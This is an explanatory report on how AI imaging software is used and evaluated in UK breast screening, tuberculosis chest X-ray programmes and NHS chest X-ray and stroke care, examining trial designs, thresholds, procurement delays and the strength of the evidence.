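The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government on screening, does not recommend AI in the NHS programme. Clarisse de Vries, first author of the Aberdeen study, says in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) that the committee has judged the evidence insufficient in both quality and quantity.

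The Aberdeen study partly answered the committee. When Mia flagged a woman whom two readers had cleared, specialists reviewed her images again, which found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by ordinary reading. The researchers also simulated 17 ways of using the software. In the main option, chosen in advance, Mia served as the second reader when it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy, and triggered the extra check when it disagreed with both readers. This would have found 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% less reading. However, the labour savings were simulated, and the study has no results yet on interval cancers.

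EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is meant to settle the matter. Its entry in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women at about 30 UK centres. Each clinic day, rather than each woman, is randomly assigned to one of three methods:

- two specialists read each mammogram, as now;
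- the software replaces the second reader;
- the software sorts mammograms for one or two readers, and sends those with very high scores to arbitration whatever the readers decide.

No earlier trial has compared the two AI methods with each other and with double reading in one programme. Each centre will use one product, also assigned at random. A separate analysis near the end of the trial will compare the companies' products on the same mammograms. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), each centre begins with a short set-up period in which two specialists still read every mammogram and can also see the AI's result. Women are included unless they opt out.

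The main analysis will cover the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. The investigators would consider one extra cancer found per 1,000 women a worthwhile gain, and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. That is a strict limit, since the NHS services in Google's study recalled about 40 women per 1,000.

The register listed 1 May 2026 as the planned start of recruitment. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial began in Cambridgeshire in November, with £10 million in public funding and plans to recruit for three years. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

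EDITH should also measure the effect of AI on interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI did. The NHS mammograms in Google's study had 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, each of EDITH's three groups would have more than 600, compared with 82 and 93 in MASAI's two groups. But the full figures are unlikely before the end of 2032 because interval cancers take three years to count. The main analysis comes earlier, so the NHS may have to decide whether to adopt AI before it knows how many of the extra cancers AI finds are overdiagnosed.

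## AI reading of chest X-rays in tuberculosis programmes

Many tuberculosis programmes have no specialist to read chest X-rays, so AI software does all the reading, whereas breast screening programmes use AI to save some of their specialists' time.

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial disease that usually attacks the lungs and spreads through the air. It is curable, but it killed about 1.13 million people in 2025, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures reported in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026). More than ten million people develop it each year, and public health authorities never learn of more than three million of them (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*). Asking people about coughs and fevers misses many of them. In India's national survey, over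 40% of people with confirmed TB reported none of the usual symptoms (The Pioneer, 2026, *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases*). A chest X-ray can show the disease earlier, but someone has to be able to read it.

### From X-ray to sputum test

A health worker takes a digital chest X-ray, often with a portable machine in a tent or a truck. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software gives the image a score, from 0 to 1 in some products and from 0 to 100 in others. A higher score means TB is more likely, but the score is not a probability, so 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of disease.

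If the score is above the programme's threshold, staff ask the person to cough up sputum. A laboratory tests the sample, usually with Xpert, an automated test that looks for the bacterium's DNA. People who test positive should start treatment. People who score below the threshold go home, although some programmes also test anyone with symptoms. Similar software can look for lung cancer, but a TB programme needs the software only to decide who gets the sputum test.

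### Why WHO accepted software in place of a reader

In its screening guidelines, WHO (2021) recommended that computer-aided detection (CAD) "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. The main reason was that countries with a lot of TB lack trained readers, and the readers they have often disagree.

The evidence on accuracy covered three products. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, reviewers compared the software's specificity at a set threshold with that of human readers in the same studies. They gave ranges because the studies' populations and settings differed too much to combine the results into one estimate. WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low and made the recommendation conditional, which lets countries decide otherwise.

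How well software compares with human readers also depends on the readers' experience. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions* compared 12 products with two TB clinicians, one expert and one less experienced, setting each product's threshold to match the clinician's sensitivity. Six products did as well as the expert, and a seventh matched only the less experienced reader. For a clinic without a radiologist, the less experienced reader is the more realistic comparison.

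By 2024 the three original products had new versions and many competitors. WHO invited makers to submit their software for an independent evaluation, as described in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The non-profit FIND first tested the products on its own platform, which holds chest X-rays, mostly from low- and middle-income countries, with laboratory results and expert readings, so companies could not choose their own test images. A WHO advisory group then reviewed the results, and in June 2025 WHO announced that six products had met its standards. Its policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), assesses screening in communities and in health facilities separately. By August 2025 another 17 products were in development or awaiting approval, according to WHO's *TB research and innovation*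 (2025).

WHO approval covers only people aged 15 and over. In children, TB often shows up as swollen lymph nodes in the chest or as faint, non-specific changes, which software trained on adults may miss. Anyone who screens positive still needs a confirmatory test before treatment. The approval does not set a threshold for a positive result, so each programme has to choose its own. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that programmes check a product again after each major update.

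### What a lower threshold costs

From June 2022 to March 2024, Sung and colleagues screened 52,835 people aged 15 and over in and around towns near Kampala, Uganda. They put up tents near health facilities, markets and transport hubs and invited anyone passing by, with or without symptoms. They used the qXR software, for which its maker, the Indian company Qure.ai, recommends a threshold of 0.5.

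The study's figures imply that about 1% of the people screened would have tested positive on Xpert. The table applies the study's estimates of sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 people, 100 of whom would test positive. It assumes that everyone above the threshold provides sputum.

| Threshold | Cases found | Cases missed | Sputum tests | Extra tests per extra case, compared with the row above |
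|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 75 | 25 | 461 | |
| 0.5 | 79 | 21 | 594 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 1,714 | 102 |
| None (test everyone) | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 829 |

Lowering the threshold finds more cases, but each additional case takes more tests. At a threshold of 0.65, the programme uses about six tests for each case it finds. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 finds 11 more cases but nearly triples the number of tests, so each additional case takes about 100 tests. Finding the last ten cases would take more than 8,000 tests.

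A threshold near 0.1 would meet WHO's minimum for a high-sensitivity screening test (90% sensitivity and 60% specificity), but whether it is the right choice depends on how many tests the laboratory has available. A programme with spare tests should lower the threshold. One that is short of tests may find more cases by keeping the threshold at 0.5 and using the remaining tests to screen a second town.

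### Low scorers without a sputum test

The number of missed cases in the table is an estimate, because Sung and colleagues did not ask for sputum from the 83% of people screened who scored below 0.1. This verification bias also affects studies of biopsies. If the researchers had counted only people with a sputum result, the software would have had a sensitivity of 100% at a threshold of 0.1, because every case they could find had scored at least that much. Its specificity would have been zero, because nobody below the threshold would have been counted.

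The researchers instead assumed that 0.1% of the low scorers would have tested positive. They based this on another Ugandan study, in which everyone had an Xpert test whatever their X-ray showed. They then repeated the analysis with other rates, up to 0.3%, the estimated share of all Ugandans who would test positive.

The choice of rate matters because the group is so large. Among 10,000 people screened, about 8,300 score below 0.1, so a rate of 0.1% means about 8 missed cases and 0.3% about 25.

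| Assumed rate among low scorers | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Sensitivity at 0.1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 0.92 |
| 0.3% | 65.6% | 74.5% | 0.83 |

The higher rate is probably too pessimistic, since it would make people with almost clear X-rays as likely to have TB as the average Ugandan. Some direct evidence supports the lower rate. Still, whether the software meets WHO's minimum sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 depends on a difference of two people in a thousand. Any programme that can spare a few thousand tests could settle the question by testing a random sample of people with low scores.

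The specificity figures are much more certain, because nearly all the people with low scores are healthy under any plausible assumption. At a threshold of 0.5, specificity was 94.8% at both rates. Sung and colleagues point out that this is higher than in earlier studies, which included only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays and so left out most of the people whom the software correctly clears.

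### Separate thresholds by age and sex

The same score can indicate a different likelihood of TB in different groups of people. In the Ugandan study, 1.2% of men had a positive sputum test, compared with 0.3% of women. Older and younger people had TB about equally often, but 26% of those aged 40 and over scored at least 0.1, compared with 9% of younger people. This is probably because more of the older people had other lung diseases or past TB.

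Sung and colleagues therefore worked out separate thresholds for four groups. For each group, they estimated how the chance of a positive test rises with the score, then found the scores at which that chance reaches 2% and 1%. At those scores, a programme does about 50 and 100 tests, respectively, to find one case.

| | Score with a 2% chance of TB | Score with a 1% chance of TB |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
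| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 | 0.44 |

By this calculation, a woman of 60 with a score of 0.8 is less likely to have TB than a man of 25 with a score of 0.5. Yet with a single threshold of 0.65, only the woman would be sent for a test.

The overall gain was small. With the 2% thresholds, the software found 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold that raised the same number of false alarms (p = 0.046). With the 1% thresholds, the gain was similar but not statistically significant. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same people, which tends to make the more complicated method look better than it is. Finding two more cases in every hundred with no additional tests is worthwhile if the software can apply the four thresholds automatically. But the gain is too small to justify delaying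 screening, since lowering a single threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 finds 11 more cases in every hundred.

### Seven products in seven countries

The Ugandan study tested only one product. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared seven products on the same X-rays from 3,901 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. All had gone to an outpatient clinic after coughing for at least two weeks. Because the products were used to triage people who were already ill, the false-alarm rates are higher than among passers-by at a market.

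The researchers set each product's threshold so that it found 90% of TB cases, then compared specificities, which ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Among 1,000 coughing patients without TB, the best product would lead to 265 unnecessary sputum tests and the worst to 691. A health ministry's choice of product could therefore more than double the number of tests needed to find the same number of cases. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and INSIGHT CXR also met WHO's 70% target for a triage test. DrAid, Genki, InferRead and Radify did not.

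Accuracy also varied by country and patient group. Much of this variation shrank when the researchers set a separate threshold for each population, as one would expect if scores simply run higher in some places than in others.

Local thresholds did not fix the problem for people living with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people who had had TB before. A new threshold helps when all the scores shift together, but not when people with and without TB get similar scores. Scars from old TB can look like active disease, and HIV can make active disease hard to see. Many of the patients were in these groups; 21% had had TB before and 13% had HIV.

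### Advanced HIV disease in Maputo

The difficulty is greatest in people whose immune systems HIV has badly damaged. They have the highest risk of dying of TB, and their X-rays can look normal even when they have it. Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, looked back at one year in a specialised clinic in Maputo, Mozambique. The clinic used qXR at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, which the national TB programme was using until it could calibrate its own.

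Doctors diagnosed TB in 116 of the 238 patients whose X-rays the software read. The software had flagged 58 of the 116, a sensitivity of 50% (95% confidence interval 41 to 59%). It did not flag 112 of the 122 patients without TB, a specificity of 92%.

| Software's reading | Patients | Diagnosed with TB |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestive of TB (0.5 or more) | 68 | 58 (85%) |
| Abnormal, but below 0.5 | 27 | 15 (56%) |
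| Normal | 143 | 43 (30%) |

Ruano Camps and colleagues suggest studying a lower threshold for such patients, but their figures show that this would help only a little. Even if the clinic had acted on every abnormal reading, it would have flagged only 73 of the 116 patients (63%), because the software read the other 43 patients' X-rays as normal. Specificity would have fallen to 82%.

These figures depend on an uncertain reference standard. Laboratory tests confirmed TB in only 24 of the 116 patients, and doctors diagnosed the rest from symptoms, other tests and their own reading of the X-ray. Some of those patients may not have had TB, which would make the software look less sensitive than it was. But it flagged 13 of the 24 confirmed cases (54%), so the unconfirmed diagnoses do not seem to explain the poor result.

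A high score was still useful in this clinic, because 85% of the patients with one had TB, and it could support a decision to start treatment. A low score could not rule out TB, because nearly a third of the patients with a "normal" reading had the disease. A programme that sent them home on the basis of the score would have done serious harm. The Maputo doctors avoided this because they made their decisions independently of the score.

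### Fitting the threshold to the laboratory

WHO's research programme on tropical diseases publishes a method for calibrating thresholds, but it requires a full research study. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières tried a quicker method while screening people from a truck in Tondo, a very crowded and poor district of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps.

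Before the team began using CAD4TB, radiologists on the truck had referred 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran the software on 641 of the earlier X-rays and found that it would have referred the same share with a threshold score of about 27 out of 100. It set the initial threshold at 25 to avoid missing cases.

The laboratory could accept only 30 samples a day from the truck, which screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. After two weeks it was referring 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, after reviewing the results and consulting staff, the team raised it again, to 32.

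| Threshold | People screened | Referred for a test | Confirmed TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 392 (4.9%) |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 239 (4.2%) |

The method is simple, and the staff accepted it. But it sets the software's threshold according to the laboratory's workload, and the last change may have caused the team to miss cases. For every 1,000 people screened, the higher threshold meant about 80 fewer referrals and 7 fewer confirmed cases. If the threshold caused the whole difference, the team missed one case for every 11 or 12 tests it saved. Sung and colleagues, in Uganda, considered finding a case worth 50 or even 100 tests, and by that standard the savings did not justify the missed cases. However, the truck moved between neighbourhoods, so some of the drop may reflect differences in who came.

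### Cases found in routine programmes

More than 22 countries supported by the Global Fund now use AI-assisted TB screening, according to the fund's director, Peter Sands, quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world’s deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026). The figure excludes countries that pay for their own software, and it counts a country with one machine the same as a country with hundreds.

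The number of X-rays needed to find one confirmed case varies widely:

| Programme | X-rays | Confirmed cases | X-rays per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manila, mobile truck | 14,739 | 633 | 23 |
| Viet Nam, district health facilities | 24,945 | 397 | 63 |
| Uganda, tents | 52,835 | 382 | 138 |
| Delhi, slum screening camps | 168,568 | 877 | 192 |

These differences mostly reflect who came and how common TB was among them, so they can't be used to rank the software. In Delhi, teams invited every resident aged 15 and over in 349 slum clusters between July 2025 and March 2026. The software flagged 18,377 people, and 16,866 of them completed a test. If TB was as common among the 1,511 who did not complete one as among those who did, the programme missed about 79 cases at this step. It missed many more because it X-rayed only about one in eleven of the clusters' estimated 1.83 million residents.

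*Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* reports a rare comparison with doctors in routine care. For nine months in 2022, both the software and local physicians read every X-ray at up to eight district facilities in Viet Nam. The software flagged 14.6% of people and the physicians 9.1%, but 387 of the 397 confirmed TB cases were people whom both had flagged. Only 10 of the 724 other people tested had TB.

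On these figures, the software added very little to what the physicians found. The comparison is incomplete because at least 1,500 of the people the software flagged had no valid sputum result, and some of them may have had TB. It also doesn't cover places with no physician to read the X-ray, where all 387 cases the software found might have been missed without it.

In Ethiopia, teams used AI to read the X-rays of more than 12,000 people in slums, villages and herding communities. The Union (2024), an international lung health organisation, announced this project alongside others in Kenya and Nigeria, and reported that the new cases pointed to TB rates almost seven times the national estimates. Part of that gap is expected, because screening teams go where they think TB is common, and a first visit finds people who have been ill for months or years as well as those who fell ill recently.

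### From a positive test to treatment

All these programmes counted the cases they detected, but a patient benefits only if somebody delivers the result and the patient starts treatment and keeps taking it for months. In Tondo, staff insisted on quick results because people there move so often that a late result may never reach them.

A count of detected cases also can't show how many people would have been diagnosed soon anyway. A study needs a comparison group without the software to show that. Ruano Camps and colleagues cite a study in Malawi by MacPherson and colleagues, in which CAD screening increased the number of TB cases found among adults with a cough. The Ugandan data come from CHASE-TB, a cluster-randomised trial that was still under way when Sung and colleagues published their accuracy results.

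Nguyen and colleagues found only limited evidence on survival, relapse-free cure or quality of life, although newer trials are starting to measure time to treatment and treatment outcomes. The case for CAD therefore rests on the inference that finding TB early should help patients and the people they would have infected, because the disease is deadly without treatment and curable with it. This argument is stronger than the equivalent one for breast cancer, where some of the tumours found would never have caused harm. But it holds only for people who get treated, and few of the published figures show whether they were.

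### Software, machines and tests

Several CAD products are on sale through the Global Drug Facility, a purchasing service run by the Stop TB Partnership.

Some makers charge per X-ray read, while others charge per device or sell the software as part of a package, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Programmes must also pay for X-ray machines, staff and sputum tests. In the Ugandan example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 almost triples the cost of testing, whatever the price of the software.

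Rapid tests are also scarce. In 2024 only eight of the 30 countries with the most TB had them at more than half of their diagnostic sites, the same eight as in 2023 (WHO, 2025). WHO now accepts tongue swabs for the Xpert test, which helps people who can't cough up sputum, but swabs use just as many test cartridges.

The availability of X-ray machines also limits the use of CAD. The clinic in Maputo installed one with American aid money in 2023, which made it the only primary-level outpatient facility in the city with CAD. Still, only 49% of its new patients with advanced HIV disease got a CAD reading, because the clinic lacked dedicated staff and the software did not connect to its other systems.

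Total funding for TB prevention, diagnosis and treatment was $6.6 billion in 2025, against a target of $22 billion a year by 2027, and international donors are cutting back. In *The TB Quarterly Update* (2026), the Global Fund advises countries to consider using X-rays with CAD first, to save cartridges. In the Ugandan example, a threshold of 0.5 reduces the number of tests from 10,000 to 594. A programme whose budget shrinks can save more by raising the threshold, but the people it then misses will not appear in its figures because it never tests them.

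## AI for chest scans and stroke in the English NHS

English hospitals, unlike many tuberculosis programmes, have radiologists to read chest X-rays, but too few. The National Health Service (NHS) therefore bought similar software mainly to decide which X-rays radiologists should read first. Around the same time, it installed software that looks for blocked arteries in stroke patients' brain scans. When it bought these systems, there was little evidence that either would improve patients' outcomes.

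### The AI Diagnostic Fund

In June 2023 the government announced £21 million to speed up the use of AI in diagnosis. NHS England, the health service's national body, shared the money among 12 imaging networks, which are groups of hospital trusts that cooperate on scanning (*AI Diagnostic Fund*). Each trust is an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Diagnostic services in Cheshire and Merseyside win funding* gives one network's share as up to £1.2 million for nine trusts, or about £130,000 each.

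A team led by University College London evaluated the programme. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 trusts took part, about half of those that run general hospitals in England. Each network chose one product for all its trusts. Sixteen companies bid for the contracts of the ten networks in the study, but only two won any. *AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists* (Hughes, 2024) reports that six networks across the country had chosen Annalise.ai by May 2024, so it was probably one of the two winners. Nine of the ten networks bought software for X-rays, and one bought software for CT scans, which show the lungs in much more detail.

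The software analyses an image soon after a radiographer takes it, marks suspicious areas and labels what it finds. In eight of the ten networks, it also moves urgent cases up the list of images waiting for a report. One network sorts cases into "critical", "high" and "standard". Some products also look for fractures or check the position of feeding tubes.

The networks told staff to finish their own reading before looking at the software's result, and to put their own judgement first. This reduces the risk of automation bias. It also means that the AI most directly influences the order in which scans are read.

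### Planned and actual dates

Ramsay and colleagues interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. They studied three networks in depth.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| Trusts using the software | | 24 of 66 in November 2024; 43 of 66 in June 2025 |

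Contracts therefore took four to ten months longer than planned. Eighteen months after the planned start, 23 trusts were still not using the software.

Pressure on hospitals led the government to set a short timetable, but it also left staff little time to meet it. Panels of radiologists, IT managers and other staff had to assess four to nine bids per network during the winter, the busiest season. Some members doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. The bids came with long technical documents and seldom explained how the product would fit local systems.

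After the panels chose, losing companies sent queries to every network, and some networks faced allegations of bias or legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so some had one trust sign for all of them and others left each trust to sign its own. Contracting delayed preparations by several weeks.

Installation was slow because the software has to connect to the systems that store a trust's images and manage its radiology work. These differ between trusts, so engineers often had to repeat the work at each one. One network had already standardised its systems and avoided this. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common system, which delayed the AI but may make the next purchase easier.

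Each trust also had its own forms for data protection and patient safety, and many would not accept another trust's. Some approval committees did not meet often. At one trust, the safety officer joined a project meeting and assessed the documents there, which sped up approval. Trusts with a dedicated project manager progressed faster, because elsewhere clinicians and other staff had to do this work on top of their normal jobs.

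None of these causes involves the software's accuracy in reading X-rays, so a more accurate product would probably have arrived just as late. Standardising IT systems and approval forms first would have helped more, but that takes longer than the few months the programme allowed.

### NICE's verdict on the evidence

In September 2023, while the networks were preparing to buy, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, published its assessment of chest X-ray AI for people referred for an X-ray by their GP. The assessment covered products from more than a dozen companies, including Annalise.ai. For this group, NICE found no evidence comparing how accurately clinicians detect lung abnormalities with and without the software. It warned that the software could lead to missed cancers or unnecessary CT scans, and might not save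 radiologists time.

NICE concluded that the NHS should not use the software for clinical decisions until there was more evidence. Hospitals that already had it could keep using it only alongside a clinician's review and as part of a proper evaluation. NICE has since renumbered the guidance without changing the recommendations.

The government replied that the fund would help to produce the missing evidence by supporting evaluations at the trusts that received the money. This is a defensible way to buy an unproven technology if the trusts can measure the results. NHS England required data from before the software arrived as a condition of releasing funds, but seven of the ten networks struggled to supply it quickly because their systems could not easily link the records.

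Chest X-ray AI may still be endorsed more widely. HTN's *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll-out* (2026) reports that NICE was considering it for a new scheme under which the NHS would pay for selected technologies nationwide.

### LungIMPACT: a trial of the queue

The best evidence on prioritisation comes from a separate randomised trial, LungIMPACT, which began in July 2023, the month after the government announced the fund. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs at five English trusts. The software was qXR, which Ugandan researchers had used to screen for tuberculosis.

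The researchers randomly assigned weekdays at each hospital to prioritisation or normal working. On prioritisation days, the radiology department received an alert listing the X-rays the software had flagged as abnormal, so that staff could report those first. On the other days there was no alert, but whoever read the X-ray could still see the software's marks. The trial therefore tested the effect of changing the queue, and can't show whether using the AI is better than not using it.

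| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly either. The median wait for any later CT scan was 53 days in both groups, but many of those scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, so the scans within 14 days are the more relevant comparison.

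The trial's estimate for time to diagnosis was less precise than its estimate for CT scans because only 558 patients had lung cancer. The confidence interval runs from a 17% shorter time to a 16% longer one. For a typical wait of 46 days, that is between eight days shorter and seven days longer, so a saving of a few days remains possible.

In the paper's counts, slightly more patients had an early CT scan on prioritisation days. About 3.4% had one within 14 days, compared with 3.0% on other days. If the alerts caused the difference, that is about four more early scans per thousand people. But the extra scans did not lead to more diagnoses, as doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 269 people from prioritisation days and 289 from other days. The team had presented better interim results at a conference in 2024, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer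 CT routing*, but the full data did not confirm them.

### Why faster reports did not mean faster diagnosis

Prioritisation saved about 13 hours in a process that takes more than six weeks. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran it. After the report, staff have to tell the patient, book a CT scan, find a clinic appointment and arrange for specialists to discuss the case. English guidelines call for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 477 patients had one within 72 hours, 172 of them on the same day.

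An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that faster reporting can shorten the time to diagnosis if the rest of the care pathway changes too. Radiographers reported each X-ray while the patient was still in the department and sent suspicious cases for a CT scan that day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although the study included only 49 cancers. In LungIMPACT, reports arrived after 34 hours instead of 47, but patients had already gone home by then.

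Woznitza and colleagues advise hospitals not to use AI to prioritise chest X-rays from GPs. The advice suits hospitals like these, where reports take a day or two, but it may not apply where reports take weeks, because the software could save far more than 13 hours there.

### When the software and the radiologist disagreed

The software's results differed from the human report on at least one finding in 30% of X-rays. Specialists reviewed 26,505 of these cases and recommended action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, but this includes 1,756 cases that nobody reviewed.) Most of the recommended actions were minor ones for the GP, but 672 were CT scans for suspected lung cancer. Doctors later diagnosed 232 lung cancers in this group.

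The researchers also looked back at all 558 lung cancers:

| First readings of the X-ray | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both found something abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Only the radiology report did | 22 | 50 days |
| Only the software did | 53 | 106 days |
| Neither did | 33 | 177 days |

The 53 cancers in the third row, nearly one in ten, are the strongest hint that the software could help some patients. If the hospitals had acted on its findings, they might have diagnosed these people about two months sooner. But "abnormal" could mean any of 29 findings, including an enlarged heart, so the software had not necessarily marked the tumour. The researchers knew of only a few clear mistakes by the people reading the X-rays.

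Acting on every such finding would also be expensive. Reviewers judged 5,783 of the software's reports of a nodule (a small round spot that may be a tumour) to be false alarms and 1,306 to be correct. As in the NHS study of mammogram arbitration, the difficulty was telling which of the many marks were correct.

### The follow-up of the fund

In March 2026, eight days before the LungIMPACT results came out, the fund's evaluators published their findings on the software in daily use. They discuss the findings in *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview on the website of the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity whose staff worked on the evaluation. Where they could measure it, the software had prioritised about 90% of images highly suspicious for cancer, and images with suspected cancer were more likely than less urgent ones to get a report within 24 hours.

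Results for the steps after the report were inconsistent. The number of people sent for follow-up rose at some trusts and fell at others, and the evaluators could not say why. Results were better at trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity, which supports Woznitza's explanation. Costs were lower than just before the software was introduced, but the gain in patients' health was negligible. The evaluators warn that their installation cost figures are incomplete.

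Many trusts were poorly equipped to monitor the software's effects, and NHS England had apparently not considered this when choosing which sites to fund. One trust had to stop using its software when the supplier went bankrupt. Staff still liked the software and valued it as a second check, and no hospital let it make decisions by itself.

In June 2026 the UK government committed another £20 million to bring the software to every trust in England by 2029. The government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* states that the software has given more than four million people a faster diagnosis or all-clear, and that radiologists now analyse scans in four days on average, compared with eight days before for the most complex cases.

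The first claim is hard to reconcile with the LungIMPACT trial, in which prioritisation did not significantly speed up diagnosis. The second claim is about reporting time, the one step that did improve in the trial, and does not show that patients learned sooner whether they had cancer. It is also based on a comparison over time, and hospitals often change other things when they install AI. Woznitza and colleagues cite two British studies in which waits fell after AI arrived, but the hospitals in both studies had also reorganised the service.

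By July 2026, AI supported one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article produced with the consultancy KPMG.

### Software for stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is large, a specialist can often remove the clot with a device threaded through the blood vessels, a procedure called thrombectomy. It can prevent severe disability, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. In England nearly three-quarters of stroke patients first go to their nearest suitable hospital, which usually can't do the procedure and often has no specialist in reading brain scans. Staff there have to recognise the blockage and transfer the patient to a hospital that can remove it.

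Stroke software checks CT scans for blocked arteries and early damage and lets doctors at both hospitals see the images at once. The NHS was using it in 86% of its regional stroke networks when the government announced the chest fund, according to The Independent's *AI to be used more widely in NHS hospitals*. It reached every stroke centre in England in summer 2024, according to NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025), about half a year later than planned.

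Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, studied the effect of AI imaging software using a national register of 452,952 stroke patients admitted to 107 hospitals from 2019 to 2023. As part of the study, 26 of these hospitals installed Brainomix 360 Stroke. The researchers compared a 14-month period before any of the 26 had the software with a 14-month period when all of them did.

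| Share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 26 hospitals in the study | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% |

NHS England's summary gives only the first row, in which the rate doubled. Much of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because the rate also rose at other hospitals, as the second row shows. If the rate at the 26 hospitals had risen in the same proportion as elsewhere, it would have reached about 3.7%. The remaining 0.9 percentage points or so, about 145 patients over 14 months, would be due to the software and anything else that set these hospitals apart. The difference between the two increases was statistically significant.

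### How much credit the software deserves

The researchers did not choose the 26 hospitals at random, and these hospitals already performed more thrombectomies than the others. A hospital that joins such a project may also be training staff and speeding up transfers. Nagaratnam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the software. Doctors also began to offer thrombectomy to more kinds of patient.

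One bias works in the opposite direction, because 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals had also adopted AI by the end of the second period, up from five. If the software helps, it raised the rate in both groups, so the gap between them understates its effect.

The researchers also compared patients within the 26 hospitals. After the software was installed, doctors used it for 54% of patients, and 5.9% of these had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. But the patients whose scans went through the software had more severe strokes and less disability before the stroke, and both make thrombectomy more likely. Staff at some hospitals may have had to send each scan to the software by hand, and doctors may have been more likely to use it when they already suspected a large blockage.

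Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only if the register recorded them. Without adjustment, the odds of thrombectomy were about 1.8 times as high with the software. The ratio fell to 1.57 after adjustment for age, severity and other factors, and to 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.58) with a second method that weighted patients to make the groups more alike. The adjustment did not include whether a large artery was blocked, which is the main factor in deciding who needs the procedure.

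Among patients transferred for thrombectomy, the median stay at the first hospital was 128 minutes with the software and 192 without it. The software was also more strongly associated with patients getting a thrombectomy when their first hospital couldn't perform one. Both findings fit the way the software is meant to work. Slightly more patients left hospital with little or no disability (47.1% with the software, 45.6% without), but the share who died there was the same. Disability six months later would be a better measure, but the register had it for only 23% of patients.

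NHS England's innovation programme paid for the study, and four of the researchers work for Brainomix, although others analysed the data. The software probably helped some patients get a thrombectomy, but the true effect is probably well below a doubling.

### Two purchases compared

The NHS had limited evidence for both the stroke and chest X-ray software when it bought them. For stroke, there were accuracy studies and a few reports from single hospitals or networks. UK and US guidelines recommended the software anyway, and Nagaratnam and colleagues write that evidence for this had been scarce. For chest X-rays, NICE had called the evidence insufficient before the first contract was signed.

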